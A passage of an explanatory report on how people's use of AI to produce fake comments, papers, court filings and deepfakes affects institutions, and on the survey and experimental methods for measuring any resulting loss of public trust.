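Language models also increase the number of papers that reviewers have to read. Pangram found several hundred fully AI-generated papers among the ICLR submissions. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, had a stricter rule in 2026 for its position papers, which argue for a point of view. Authors had to attest that they had written these papers substantially themselves, so any largely AI-written paper came with a false statement.

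NeurIPS (2026) used a Pangram detector that divides a paper into passages and reports the percentage it classifies as AI-generated. The organisers first used passages of 250 to 350 words, then repeated the analysis with passages of about 100 words.

| Length of passages | Papers scoring at least 50% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 to 350 words | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| About 100 words | 62.3% | 12.7% | 2.2% |

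The share of papers scoring 100% for AI use falls from more than a quarter to one in 46 when the same papers are checked in short passages instead of long ones. Long passages can exaggerate AI use, because a few AI-written sentences may be enough to flag a whole passage. Short passages miss some AI use. When the organisers had ChatGPT write ten position papers, all ten scored 100% with long passages and none did with short ones. The trend over time is more reliable than the share found with either passage length. With long passages in both years, the share scoring 100% rose from 8.2% in 2025 to 28.2% in 2026.

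The organisers rejected 178 papers, or 18.4% of submissions, without review. For another 123, they gave authors a chance to prove they had done the thinking, for example with saved earlier drafts. In 79 of the 178 rejections, a fairly high score counted against the authors because one of them had submitted several papers alone or had another paper rejected. In 22 cases, a moderate score was enough because the authors had denied using AI or failed to declare it.

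Their main argument was about the time spent checking submissions. An author who submits AI-written text saves hours of writing, but reviewers then spend hours working out whether the text makes sense and whether the author meant it. The saved-versions rule shifts some of that work to the author. It could also wrongly flag honest authors who wrote in a program that keeps no history, so it reduces reviewers' work partly by making false alarms more harmful.

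### Fake comments before language models

Fake comments were a serious problem for public consultations before chatbots existed. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. In a 2021 report, which Arbel (2021) described at the time, the New York Attorney General found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. This share, about four-fifths, is close to that in the invented consultation.

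Two sources account for most of the fake comments. The broadband industry funded a $4.2 million campaign that produced 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal. The campaign hired marketing companies to recruit supporters with gift cards and prize draws, but nearly all of them made up the responses, according to the passages of the report quoted by Common Dreams (2021). Another 7.7 million comments apparently came from one college student in California, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

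The investigators counted the fake comments and traced who had paid for many of them. They inferred the effect on the FCC, saying that many of the comments gave it "cover" for the repeal. Fake comments supported both sides of the debate, and the investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had known about the fraud, according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021). Three of the marketing companies agreed to pay $4.4 million, as reported in Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*. A state official, not the agency that had received the comments, obtained the penalty four years after the consultation.

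At $4.2 million for 8.5 million comments, each fake cost about 50 cents, so floods were affordable without language models. Language models added variety. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used an early language model to write about 1,000 comments on Idaho's proposed changes to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and submitted them to a federal website. They made up more than half of all the comments received. Weiss then told the agency what he had done and asked it to withdraw them. In a follow-up test, people did no better than guessing at telling the machine's comments from human ones. The experiment tested whether false comments could get in unnoticed, but it could not show whether they would have changed the decision, because Weiss withdrew them.

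### The campaign against air rules in California

The best-documented recent case of mass commenting involved the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025, its board voted seven to five to reject rules intended to reduce smog, after the district received more than 20,000 comments opposing them. According to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, a spokesperson called that number unusually high.

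The *Los Angeles Times* later used public records to trace the comments to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for campaigns. Government Technology reports that a public affairs consultant took credit for the campaign. Some of the comments carried the names of people who had not known about them or agreed to them, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call for Investigation Into AI Campaign* (2026). That article covers calls to investigate a second campaign that used residents' identities to influence air regulators.

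The number of comments and the company that sent them are well established, but the share that was false and the role of AI are not. Government Technology says it is unclear how the campaign used AI, and CiviClick did not answer the newspaper's questions. The software might have written each letter, adjusted a template's wording, or only chosen whom to contact. The effect on the vote is also uncertain. Two members could have reversed the result by changing sides, but they may have had other reasons to oppose the rules.

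Agency staff tried to verify a small sample of the comments, which is the right method but hard to carry out. Suppose an agency writes to 200 randomly chosen commenters and 40 reply, of whom ten say they never sent a comment. That is a quarter of the replies, but the share of false comments in the whole sample could be anywhere from 5%, if everyone who ignored the letter was genuine, to 85%, if none of them was. To narrow that range, staff would have to telephone or visit people, which takes far longer than reading their letters.

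In March 2026, nine months after the vote, state lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026). An investigation could identify a culprit, but it would not change how the agency receives comments. At little expense, the agency could email each commenter a link and count only the comments from people who click it. This would stop anyone from using a resident's name without access to that resident's email, but not a sender who sets up thousands of new addresses.

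### When more submissions mean wider access

A rise in submissions can also be beneficial, as Perlman argued about legal advice. Georgetown Law objects to calling people without lawyers a "burden" on the courts for using the only help they can afford. By the same argument, a platform that helps a busy resident send a letter to an air regulator serves democracy, provided the resident agrees with the letter. If all 20,000 Californians had agreed with their letters, it would matter little that software wrote them.

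*How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026) reports that Judge Braswell and many of her colleagues find cases easier to rule on when people have used AI to prepare them, though the extra filings may add to the judges' work. An unclear handwritten complaint also takes time to check. In the formula, AI could raise N while lowering s.

If people were mainly using AI to file hopeless cases, judges should be dismissing a much larger share of cases than before. Among cases without lawyers that ended within 180 days, Shah and Levy found that judges dismissed about 60% before capable AI and 63% afterwards. Settlements rose from 20% to 23%, clear losses fell from 19% to 13%, and clear wins stayed below 1%. Georgetown Law takes the fall in losses as a sign that people may be doing better, but the rise in dismissals offsets half of that fall, so many more people are getting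 results about as good as before.

The absolute numbers strengthen the access argument. Settlements in these cases rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900, so roughly 500 more people each quarter left court with some kind of agreement. Dismissals rose by about 1,300. Whether the additional settlements outweigh the additional dismissals depends on facts missing from the court records, such as what the settlements were worth and whether some of these people would otherwise have hired a lawyer and done better.

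The argument is limited by how much time people have to read the filings. Congress sets the number of federal judges and has barely raised it since 1990. If filings double and judges' hours do not, each person gets less attention, including those AI helped file. Shah and Levy suggest sending simple cases to magistrate judges or letting judges use AI themselves. They write that current guidance forbids federal judges from drafting opinions with AI, but the Senate Judiciary Committee describes the July 2025 interim guidance as allowing "use of and experimentation with AI tools". The orders from Mississippi and New Jersey show what can go wrong if judges save time on drafting but don't use some of it to check the drafts.

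Access does not excuse false inputs, and invented citations can hurt the people AI was supposed to help. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that most cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, and recommends free tools for checking citations before filing. Liu and colleagues want courts to go further and give the public free access to all legal opinions, as Canada largely does. A tenant who can check citations at home saves a clerk from having to do it and is less likely to lose the judge's confidence by citing a nonexistent case.

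## Measuring trust with surveys and tracing a decline to AI

Court files can show how many citations were false, but not whether people still trust courts. Researchers usually measure trust with surveys, which can detect large changes, but it is much harder to work out whether AI caused them.

### How two surveys ask about trust

The OECD Trust Survey asks people how much they trust an institution on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). Answers from 6 to 10 count as high or moderately high trust, 5 as neutral, and 0 to 4 as low or no trust. The latest round covered 33 member countries and five candidate countries, mostly between September and November 2025. The OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) reports that, on average across the member countries, 40% of people trusted their national government and 43% had low or no trust in it. On average, 63% trusted the police,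 54% the courts and 40% the news media.

The annex to the OECD's full report (2026) gives a total of 76,927 valid responses, with about 2,000 each from most countries. In most countries, respondents belonged to online panels of people who had signed up for market research. The survey companies filled quotas for age, sex, education and region, so that each sample resembled the adult population in those respects.

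The polling company Gallup has asked Americans about their confidence in institutions since 1973. Its interviewers telephone people at random, read out a list of institutions in random order, and ask whether they have "a great deal", "quite a lot", "some" or "very little" confidence in each. Gallup's *June Wave 1 Final Topline* (2026) gives the results for 1,001 adults. The main figure is the share who chose either of the top two answers, which was 27% for the Supreme Court, 17% each for newspapers and the criminal justice system, and 9% for Congress.

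These surveys do not show that Americans trust their courts far less than people in OECD countries do, because Gallup's 17% excludes the 41% of respondents who had "some" confidence in the criminal justice system. Counting them would raise the figure to 58%. The United States did not take part in the OECD survey, but the Partnership for Public Service, an American nonprofit, put the OECD's question about national government to Americans in spring 2026. Its *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies* reports that only 27% trusted the federal government.

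Reducing a scale to one percentage can also hide a change. If everyone who had answered 9 on the OECD's scale answered 6 the next time, the share counted as trusting the institution would stay the same. A researcher looking for slow damage should therefore examine the full distribution of answers.

### What the answers may mean

The OECD defines trust as a person's belief that an institution will meet their expectations of good behavior. This is close to a judgment of reliability, but people's survey answers also depend on who is in power. In the OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026), 54% of people who voted for a governing party, or would have, trusted the national government, compared with 28% of others.

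Because of this gap, an election can change the national average even if each group is as trusting as before. If half the population supports the governing parties, the two figures give an average of 41%. If the election brings in a coalition that only 40% support, the average falls to about 38%. An analyst could mistake this drop for a loss of faith in how the government works.

Party loyalty also affects trust in institutions that are supposed to be neutral. Supporters of governing parties were 12 percentage points more likely than others to trust the police. The gap for the national civil service widened from 10 points in 2021 to 15 in 2025, because trust fell among people who had not voted for the government. In Gallup's poll, 52% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats had confidence in the Supreme Court.

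Money worries and the general mood also affect trust in government. The OECD found that 35% of people with financial concerns trusted the national government, compared with 53% of people without them. In Greece, trust in the government fell from over 50% in 2004 to 7% in 2012, during a severe economic crisis. But trust does not always recover when conditions improve. Greek unemployment fell from 16% in 2020 to 8.5% in 2025, yet the share of people who trusted the government dropped from 32% to 24% between the last two rounds of the OECD survey.

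Some evidence suggests that people also judge performance. The OECD compared respondents' trust with their views on how governments work, adjusting for factors such as age, education and party support. A belief that the government uses the best available evidence was among the strongest predictors of trust. But the OECD's *Technical details about the data collection and regression analysis* warns that such links need not be causal and probably run in both directions. People who already trust a government may assume that it uses good evidence.

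The kind of trust most relevant to AI misuse may be narrower than any of these. A Democrat who dislikes the Supreme Court's rulings may still be sure that a judgment on its website is genuine. A wave of forged judgments could destroy that confidence without changing the Democrat's answer to Gallup, which was already "very little". It would be more useful to ask people how likely they are to believe that an official-looking court document is real.

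### Measurement invariance

Comparing trust across countries or years requires measurement invariance, which means that a question measures the same thing in the same way each time. Researchers often test for it with a simple model of how people answer:

answer = a + b × trust + error

Here, *trust* is an attitude that nobody can observe directly, *a* is the starting point for people's answers, and *b* is how strongly their answers respond to trust. Suppose people in two countries trust their courts equally, but people in the second tend to rate everything one point higher. If the typical answer is 5 in the first country, it will be 6 in the second. The OECD would then count the typical person as neutral in the first country and trusting in the second.

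Invariance has three main levels. Configural invariance means that the same questions group together everywhere, as when people who trust the police also tend to trust the courts. Metric invariance also requires *b* to be equal, which lets researchers compare how trust relates to other things, such as income. Scalar invariance requires *a* to be equal as well, and researchers need it to compare average trust fairly.

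In *Testing the Measurement Invariance of Political Trust across the Globe*, Breustedt (2018) tested whether survey questions about trust in six institutions measure the same thing across 32 democracies. The model that worked best separated institutions that make political decisions, such as parliaments, from those that carry out the law, such as courts. This basic structure held in only 19 countries, and only after Breustedt left out the civil service, whose duties vary by country. Full invariance held in just three countries. Breustedt also notes that translation may change how people in different countries see the difference between "a great deal" and "quite a lot" of trust.

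Comparing a country with its own past avoids some of these problems, but the wording of the question has to stay the same. In Japan, the share of people who trusted the national government rose by 22 percentage points between 2021 and 2025, after the OECD replaced a term meaning "central government" with one closer to "national administrative bodies". Trust in Japanese local government rose by 12 points over the same period, so some of the increase may be real, but nobody can say how much.

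AI could change the meaning of a question even if the wording stays the same. Someone asked about "the news media" in 2021 might have thought of newspapers and television. In 2026 the same person might think of videos in a social media feed, many of them made with AI. Their answer could fall from 7 to 4 even if they trusted newspapers as much as before. A pollster could check for this by giving a random half of the sample a definition of "news media" and comparing the two halves.

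### The smallest change a survey can detect

Surveys also vary by chance, because each one reaches different people. Researchers often plan for 80% power, meaning that if trust really changes by a given amount, four out of five pairs of surveys will show a statistically significant difference. The smallest change that meets this standard is approximately:

smallest change = 2.8 × √[2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ n]

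The share who trust the institution is *p*, and *n* is the number of people in each survey. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84, for 80% power. With trust at 40%, the results are:

| People in each survey | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|
| 500 | 8.7 points |
| 1,000 | 6.1 points |
| 2,000 | 4.3 points |
| 10,000 | 1.9 points |
| 38,000 | 1.0 point |

Suppose a fake video of a judge taking a bribe reaches a fifth of a country's 50 million adults, and 40% of those viewers trusted the courts before seeing it. If one in ten of those trusting viewers loses that trust, national trust falls by 0.8 percentage points, or 400,000 people. Two surveys of 10,000 people each would probably not detect the change.

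The formula assumes simple random samples, in which every adult is equally likely to be selected and everyone selected answers. Real surveys are less precise. Gallup reports a margin of error of 4 points, which includes the effect of weighting its sample to match the population, while a simple random sample of 1,001 people would have a margin of about 3. Gallup's sample is therefore about as precise as a simple random sample of roughly 600 people, and the smallest change it can reliably detect is closer to 8 points than 6.

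People who join the OECD's online panels may differ from everyone else in ways that quotas don't correct, and a larger panel would not remove this bias. People can also misuse panels by submitting automated responses. If 200 of the 2,000 responses in one country came from a program that always answered 7, measured trust would rise from 40% to 46%.

Averaging across countries gives more precision. For the 29 member countries in both of the last two rounds, the same formula gives a smallest detectable change of about 0.8 percentage points in their average. Average trust in national government went from 40.0% to 40.7%, so it may have risen slightly or not at all. A large fall is unlikely unless the panels became biased toward higher trust.

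### Declines that began before generative AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, five months after that year's Gallup poll. The table shows the share of Americans with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in six institutions.

| Institution | 1998 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | 50% | 25% | 27% |
| Criminal justice system | 24% | 14% | 17% |
| Newspapers | 33% | 16% | 17% |
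| Television news | 34% | 11% | 14% |
| Congress | 28% | 7% | 9% |
| Medical system | 40% | 38% | 28% |

Confidence in the first five institutions fell steeply before ChatGPT existed and has not fallen since. The small rises since 2022 could be due to chance. Almost all of the decline in confidence in the medical system, by contrast, came after 2022. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* attributes some of the lost confidence in medicine to a backlash against COVID-19 policies, though the timing makes it easy to blame medical misinformation written with AI instead. Its other explanations for falling confidence in institutions include recessions, inflation, the Iraq War, the Supreme Court's abortion ruling and growing political polarisation.

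Trust has risen in some countries and fallen in others. Gallup's *Global Confidence in Institutions* (2026) reports that median confidence in courts and elections across the countries it surveys is higher than it was 20 years ago. The OECD reports that between 2023 and 2025, trust in the national government fell from 34% to 22% in France and rose from 37% to 51% in South Korea. People in both countries could use much the same AI systems, so access to AI can't explain the difference.

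AI may still have done damage. If AI deception lowered confidence in courts by three points while an improving economy raised it by three, the surveys would show no change. To estimate the effect of AI, a researcher needs to know how confidence would have changed without it.

### Comparison groups, staggered rollouts and sudden events

A comparison group can help estimate how trust would have changed without the misuse. Suppose people submit large amounts of forged evidence to one county's court, and trust in that court falls from 54% to 46%. In a similar county with no known forgeries, it falls from 54% to 50%. If trust would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both counties, the forgeries account for four points of the eight-point fall.

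That assumption could fail if, for instance, a factory closed in the first county during the same period. News of the forgeries might also reach the second county and lower trust there, which would make the estimate too small. The method also needs many respondents because it uses four surveys instead of two. With 1,000 people in each, the smallest effect it can reliably detect is about nine points, more than twice the estimate in this example.

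The simpler comparison, between people who use AI and people who don't, is hard to interpret because the two groups probably differ in age, education and politics. People who have never used a chatbot can also see a fake video or read a false comment, so they are exposed too.

A staggered rollout offers more comparisons. If a company releases a video generator in different countries over two years, researchers can compare trust in countries that have it with trust in countries still waiting. This helps separate the effect of the tool from worldwide events such as a rise in energy prices. But companies may launch first in rich countries, where trust was already changing differently, and someone in an early country can make a fake about a judge in a later one. If the rollout took only six months, a survey held every two years could also miss the whole period when only some countries had the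 tool.

Courts could create a better test by introducing protections in stages. For example, a court system could install citation-checking software in ten randomly chosen districts each year. Researchers could then compare trust in the courts between districts that had the software and those still waiting for it. They would have to account for publicity about the software, because people might trust a court less after learning that it needed to check for fake citations.

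A sudden event can help researchers trace the cause of a decline in trust if it happens while a survey is under way. Gallup's 2026 poll ran from 1 to 15 June. If a fake recording of a Supreme Court justice had spread on 8 June, researchers could have compared people interviewed before that day with people interviewed afterwards. Most economic and political trends would have changed too little in those two weeks to explain a difference between the groups.

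However, people who answer the telephone on the first day may differ from those who answer after a week of calls. With about 500 people in each half, the poll would miss most effects smaller than about nine points. If journalists exposed the recording within hours, the comparison would measure the combined effect of the fake and the news about it. It would not measure a slow loss of trust caused by thousands of smaller deceptions. Researchers can avoid many of these problems by randomly choosing who sees a deception, though usually on a smaller scale.

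### The attributable fraction

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many cases of lung cancer are due to smoking. They use the population attributable fraction, the share of cases that would not have occurred without the exposure:

attributable fraction = p × (RR − 1) ÷ [1 + p × (RR − 1)]

In this formula, *p* is the share of people exposed. *RR*, the relative risk, is the probability of the outcome among exposed people divided by what it would have been without the exposure.

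Suppose 1,000 people trust the courts, and AI deception reaches 300 of them. Over a year, 10% of the unexposed people and 15% of the exposed people stop trusting the courts, so the relative risk is 1.5. In total, 115 people lose trust, 70 of them unexposed and 45 exposed. Without the deception, 100 would have lost trust. The additional 15 are 13% of the 115, which matches the formula's result.

For AI and trust in institutions, neither the share of people exposed nor the relative risk is known. Researchers can't find the share exposed by asking people, because victims of a successful deception don't notice it. To estimate the relative risk, researchers need a similar group of people who weren't exposed, and such people become harder to find as AI spreads. If the share exposed could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, and the relative risk anywhere from 1.05 to 2, the attributable fraction would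 range from 0.5% to 47%.

Even if the fraction of lost trust attributed to each cause is precise, the fractions can add up to more than 100%, because one loss can depend on several causes. If a voter loses trust in an election only because a politician they admire shares an AI-made fake, removing either the politician's post or the fake would have prevented the loss, so an analyst could correctly attribute it to both. The formula also counts people who stop trusting an institution when their trust was not warranted in the first place.

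### Worry about AI and loss of trust

Pollsters can ask about AI directly, but the answers may reflect people's expectations more than any damage. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports on a new question in the 2025 survey, in which people rated their confidence that government agencies would achieve six outcomes if they used AI in the future.

| Outcome | Share who were confident |
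|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human oversight of critical decisions | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about how and where AI is used | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

About 35% of people were not confident of any of the six. This is evidence of widespread scepticism but not of a decline in trust, because the OECD had not asked the question before and respondents were predicting the future. Up to a quarter gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know. The question also concerns governments' own use of AI, so it does not measure the effects of people using AI to deceive governments.

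The direction of causation is also unclear. The OECD found that people who trust their government tend to be more optimistic about its use of AI, but countries with high trust are not necessarily more optimistic. Someone who expects the government to misuse every new technology will expect it to misuse AI, so their pessimism about AI may result from low trust rather than cause it.

Surveys that ask whether people worry about AI's effect on trust in news, elections or courts don't show whether those people have lost trust themselves. Suppose 70% of people say they worry that AI fakes will make election results harder to trust. Some of them may have stopped trusting elections years ago, and others may trust the results completely but fear that their neighbours will be fooled. Asking "Has AI made you trust elections less?" comes closer to measuring lost trust, but it requires people to work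 out why their own opinions changed, and they may name AI because the question mentions it.

A pollster could learn more by asking the same people about their trust in elections every few months and asking about AI only at the end of each interview. If trust later fell among people who had become more worried about AI, but not among similar people who hadn't, that would be some evidence of a link, though something else might have caused both changes.

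General trust surveys so far show little sign of the decline that people worry about. Across the 29 countries in the last two rounds of the OECD survey, average trust rose from 39% to 41% for the news media and from 54% to 55% for courts. These averages can hide odd results in individual countries. In the United Kingdom, trust in the news media rose from 19% to 37% while trust in the courts fell from 62% to 55%. A researcher should check whether the survey's method changed before looking for causes in British politics or AI.

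In the United States, the Weidenbaum Center's *Party, Place, and Pocketbooks* found that trust in the federal government was low but stable between May 2025 and March 2026. It suggests that trust is dividing by party, place and economic security rather than simply disappearing.

### Expert ratings

Another approach is to ask experts about the institutions themselves. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg asks specialists on each country to rate features such as the independence of its courts and the fairness of its elections. A statistical model combines their ratings and allows for some experts being stricter than others. These ratings concern trustworthiness, which public surveys can't measure well. An expert who knows that judges take orders from a minister can give the courts a low rating even if most citizens trust them.

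But news coverage may influence experts too, and their standards may change. In 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng compared expert ratings with facts that need less judgment, such as how often governments lose elections. They found little evidence of a global decline in democracy over the previous decade and suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic. V-Dem researchers disputed that bias explained the decline in their ratings and replied that such facts cover only part of democracy. For example, a government that has taken control of the television stations can still win elections that are fair on paper.

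Adding more experts would not settle the dispute. If five experts make independent errors of about half a point, the error in their average is about 0.2 points. But if they have all read the same alarming articles and each lowers their rating by half a point, the average falls by half a point however many experts take part. Such shared errors are a particular risk for AI, because warnings that it will destroy institutions could lower the ratings before any destruction occurs. Citing those ratings as evidence for the warnings would then be circular.

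National ratings are also too broad to isolate AI misuse. An expert who rates the independence of a country's judges once a year has no reason to lower the rating when lawyers file 300 false citations. V-Dem could ask specifically about forged evidence, but its experts would need data from the courts to answer well.

V-Dem could partly test whether its experts are growing more pessimistic. It already asks experts to rate short descriptions of invented countries, which helps it compare strict and lenient raters. If it gave the same experts the same descriptions every few years, any fall in their ratings would have to reflect a change in their standards.

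## Experiments on whether AI deception lowers trust

When researchers choose at random who sees a fake, those who see it and those who don't are alike on average in age, politics and everything else. If trust then differs between the groups by more than chance would explain, the fake caused the difference. Surveys of national trends can't show whether fakes caused a change in trust. But most of these experiments last only a few minutes, and many measure something other than trust in an institution, such as belief in one video.

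Researchers usually report results in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations moves a typical person from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile, while an effect of 0.05 moves them to the 52nd.

### The fake Obama video

In 2018 the news site BuzzFeed published a deepfake in which Barack Obama seemed to call Donald Trump an obscene name. Halfway through, the video revealed that the comedian Jordan Peele was speaking the words. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, used the video in the first experiment on whether political deepfakes deceive people. They showed each of 2,005 British adults one of three versions, two of which stopped before the reveal, and then asked whether Obama had ever called Trump that name.

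| Version | Answered "yes" | Answered "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| First deceptive clip, 4 seconds | 14.9% | 35.1% |
| Second deceptive clip, 26 seconds | 16.4% | 36.9% |
| Full video with the reveal | 16.9% | 27.5% |

The deceptive clips fooled no more people than the full video did, but they left more people unsure.

The evidence that the clips lowered trust is much weaker. Vaccari and Chadwick asked how much people trusted news on social media, on a four-point scale from "a great deal" to "not at all". The deceptive clips raised the share of unsure people by 0.085, and unsure people scored 0.175 lower on trust, after adjustment for their trust before the video. Vaccari and Chadwick multiplied these figures to estimate that the clips lowered trust by 0.015 through uncertainty. The clips' remaining effect was a rise of 0.005, so the total difference between the groups was a fall of about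 0.01, well within the margin of error.

The argument therefore depends on the link between uncertainty and trust, but the experiment did not randomly assign who became uncertain. Some people may have answered "I don't know" because they were already growing warier of social media. Everyone in the experiment also saw some version of the deepfake, so the reveal may have raised trust without the clips having lowered it.

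In *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media*, Vaccari and Chadwick predicted a spiral in which uncertainty leads to distrust, then to cynicism, and cynical people share material more carelessly. Their experiment did not test cynicism or sharing, and they asked participants only about news on social media. Chadwick later advised readers to ignore the *Washington Post*'s headline on a summary of the study because it "somewhat misrepresents our findings".

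Later studies also give little reason to think that deepfakes are unusually deceptive. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes two experiments from autumn 2020 with 5,724 Americans. Deepfakes made people think worse of the politician shown, but other kinds of fake news and ordinary attack advertisements did so by similar amounts. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* covers experiments in the United States and the Netherlands, with three waves of questions, in which fake videos damaged politicians' reputations even among viewers who realised they were fake. These results show harm to politicians, but not whether viewers trusted elections or parliaments less.

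### Warnings that make people doubt real videos

*The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) tested whether a warning helps people tell real videos from fake ones, using two online experiments in 2020. In the first, 1,396 Americans watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake version. Within each group, half also saw a warning above the video that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said. Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that the video was fake, on a seven-point scale.

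The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and 0.73 points for the real recording. People could not tell the two apart with or without the warning, but it made them more suspicious of both.

The second experiment used a real politician, Mitt Romney. The 1,925 participants, who knew that he was a Republican, watched a genuine 2002 clip in which he promised to protect abortion rights. The warning raised the share who thought the clip was fake from 24.2% to 34.6%. It also reduced by 14.1 percentage points the share who agreed that Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion, so it left some people with a false belief about his record.

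The harm such a warning does depends on how common fakes are. In the first experiment, the warning raised the share of people who called the deepfake a fake by 11.2 percentage points. In the second, it raised the share who rejected the real clip by 10.4 points. Suppose the same effects held for someone who watches 100 political videos, five of them fake. The warning would lead that viewer, on average, to catch about 0.6 more fakes and reject about ten more genuine videos.

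Warnings outside the experiments may do less damage, because Ternovski and colleagues placed theirs directly above the video, while most people hear about deepfakes on the news and may watch a politician days later. They did not test how quickly the suspicion fades or whether repeated warnings strengthen it. In the first experiment, 4.9% of the group that saw the real video without a warning dropped out, compared with 1.8% in the other groups, so the researchers calculated their margins of error from worst-case assumptions about the missing answers.

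More informative messages may also work better. A later study found, according to one of its researchers in The Conway Daily Sun, that written information and interactive games both improved people's ability to spot political deepfakes. A warning that fakes exist gives viewers a reason for doubt without helping them decide what to doubt. Lessons on what to look for can help with that, though they will go out of date as the fakes improve.

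### The liar's dividend

A person caught doing something wrong can take advantage of this general doubt. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit the liar's dividend. It works in steps:

1. People learn that anyone can make a convincing fake.
2. Genuine evidence of somebody's misconduct comes out.
3. That person says that the evidence is fake.
4. Some people become less sure of the evidence, or find in the claim a reason to stay loyal.
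5. The person keeps support that they would otherwise have lost.
6. After many such claims, people trust all evidence less, which makes the next claim more believable.

Suspicion of deepfakes can do harm even when nobody has made one. In Gabon, a rumour spread that a video of the president was a deepfake, and soldiers who attempted a coup a week later cited the video as one of their reasons. MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn't the deepfakes themselves* reports that forensic analysis never found any manipulation. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), on the conflict in Sudan, distinguishes deepfakes, which lead people to believe something false, from the suspicion of deepfakes, which leads them to reject something true.

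In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested the middle steps in five experiments with 15,287 Americans between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned about a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive. Some then read an invented reply from the politician. In one reply, the politician claimed that nobody can know what is true any more. In another, the politician blamed political opponents for spreading a false story.

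When participants read about the scandal, the appeal to uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations compared with silence, and the attack on opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, 44% of people opposed the politician when he or she stayed silent, compared with 32% to 34% when the politician claimed misinformation. Even supporters of the other party became less hostile. In a further test, Schiff and colleagues found that a fact-check can remove this gain in support.

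When participants watched the scandal on video, neither reply raised support for the politician in the first experiment. In a repeat in November 2022, the attack on opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations, but the appeal to uncertainty still had no detectable effect. Schiff and colleagues think people find video harder to dismiss, but they also point out that the replies to video and text differed. The politician claimed the video was a deepfake, which implies that somebody went to the trouble of making one, but only had to deny the written report.

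These results predate today's video generators, and the protection that video gave in 2021 may not last. Between the two video experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%. This may be one reason the attack on opponents worked in the second experiment, but that experiment also took place just after an election, when party loyalties may have been stronger.

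It is also unclear how much of the liar's dividend comes from AI. One experiment compared the appeal to uncertainty with an apology and with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. The appeal earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology but only 0.06 more than the plain denial, and the second difference could be due to chance. Politicians denied true stories long before deepfakes, so most of the benefit may come from denial itself. To isolate AI's effect, researchers would have to vary whether people know that convincing fakes exist, which these experiments did not do.

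The sixth step has little support so far. Schiff and colleagues expected claims of misinformation to reduce trust in the media, but they found no such effect in the experiments that compared these claims with the politician saying nothing. Trust may already have been too low to fall much further, since only 23% to 33% of people trusted the media when the politician said nothing. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the appeal to uncertainty than after an apology, but the apology may have raised trust by confirming that the journalists were right.

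An institution can suffer harm even if trust in the media stays the same. Elections are supposed to let voters punish misconduct, and they do this less well if a politician avoids punishment by falsely claiming that real evidence is fake.

### Readers of the Süddeutsche Zeitung

Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, measured what people did as well as what they said. They worked with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German newspaper. In February and March 2025, the newspaper invited subscribers by email, and 1% of its website's visitors through a pop-up, to take a short picture quiz. A random half of the 17,199 participants had to identify which pictures AI had generated. The other half saw only real pictures and had to name the countries shown. Participants got 28% of the AI questions right, compared with 88% of the geography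 questions.

Afterwards, both groups rated how serious a problem they considered realistic disinformation, from 0 to 6. The AI quiz raised this concern by about 0.3 standard deviations, although the average answer was already 5.6. It also reduced people's trust, rated from 0 to 3, in every news source on the list.

| Source | Average trust after the geography quiz | Effect of the AI quiz | Effect as a share of the average |
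|---|---|---|---|
| *Süddeutsche Zeitung* | 2.91 | −0.019 | −0.7% |
| ARD and ZDF (public television) | 2.8 | −0.023 | −0.8% |
| *Bild* (tabloid newspaper) | 0.82 | −0.049 | −6% |
| Instagram | 0.76 | −0.047 | −6% |
| TikTok | 0.26 | −0.020 | −8% |
| X | 0.25 | −0.031 | −12% |

These effects are small. The fall in trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* is equivalent to one reader in 50 moving down one step on the scale. Trust falls by about 0.05 standard deviations for each source taken separately, and by about 0.1 for an index that combines them. The first version of the paper (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) gives the index figure.

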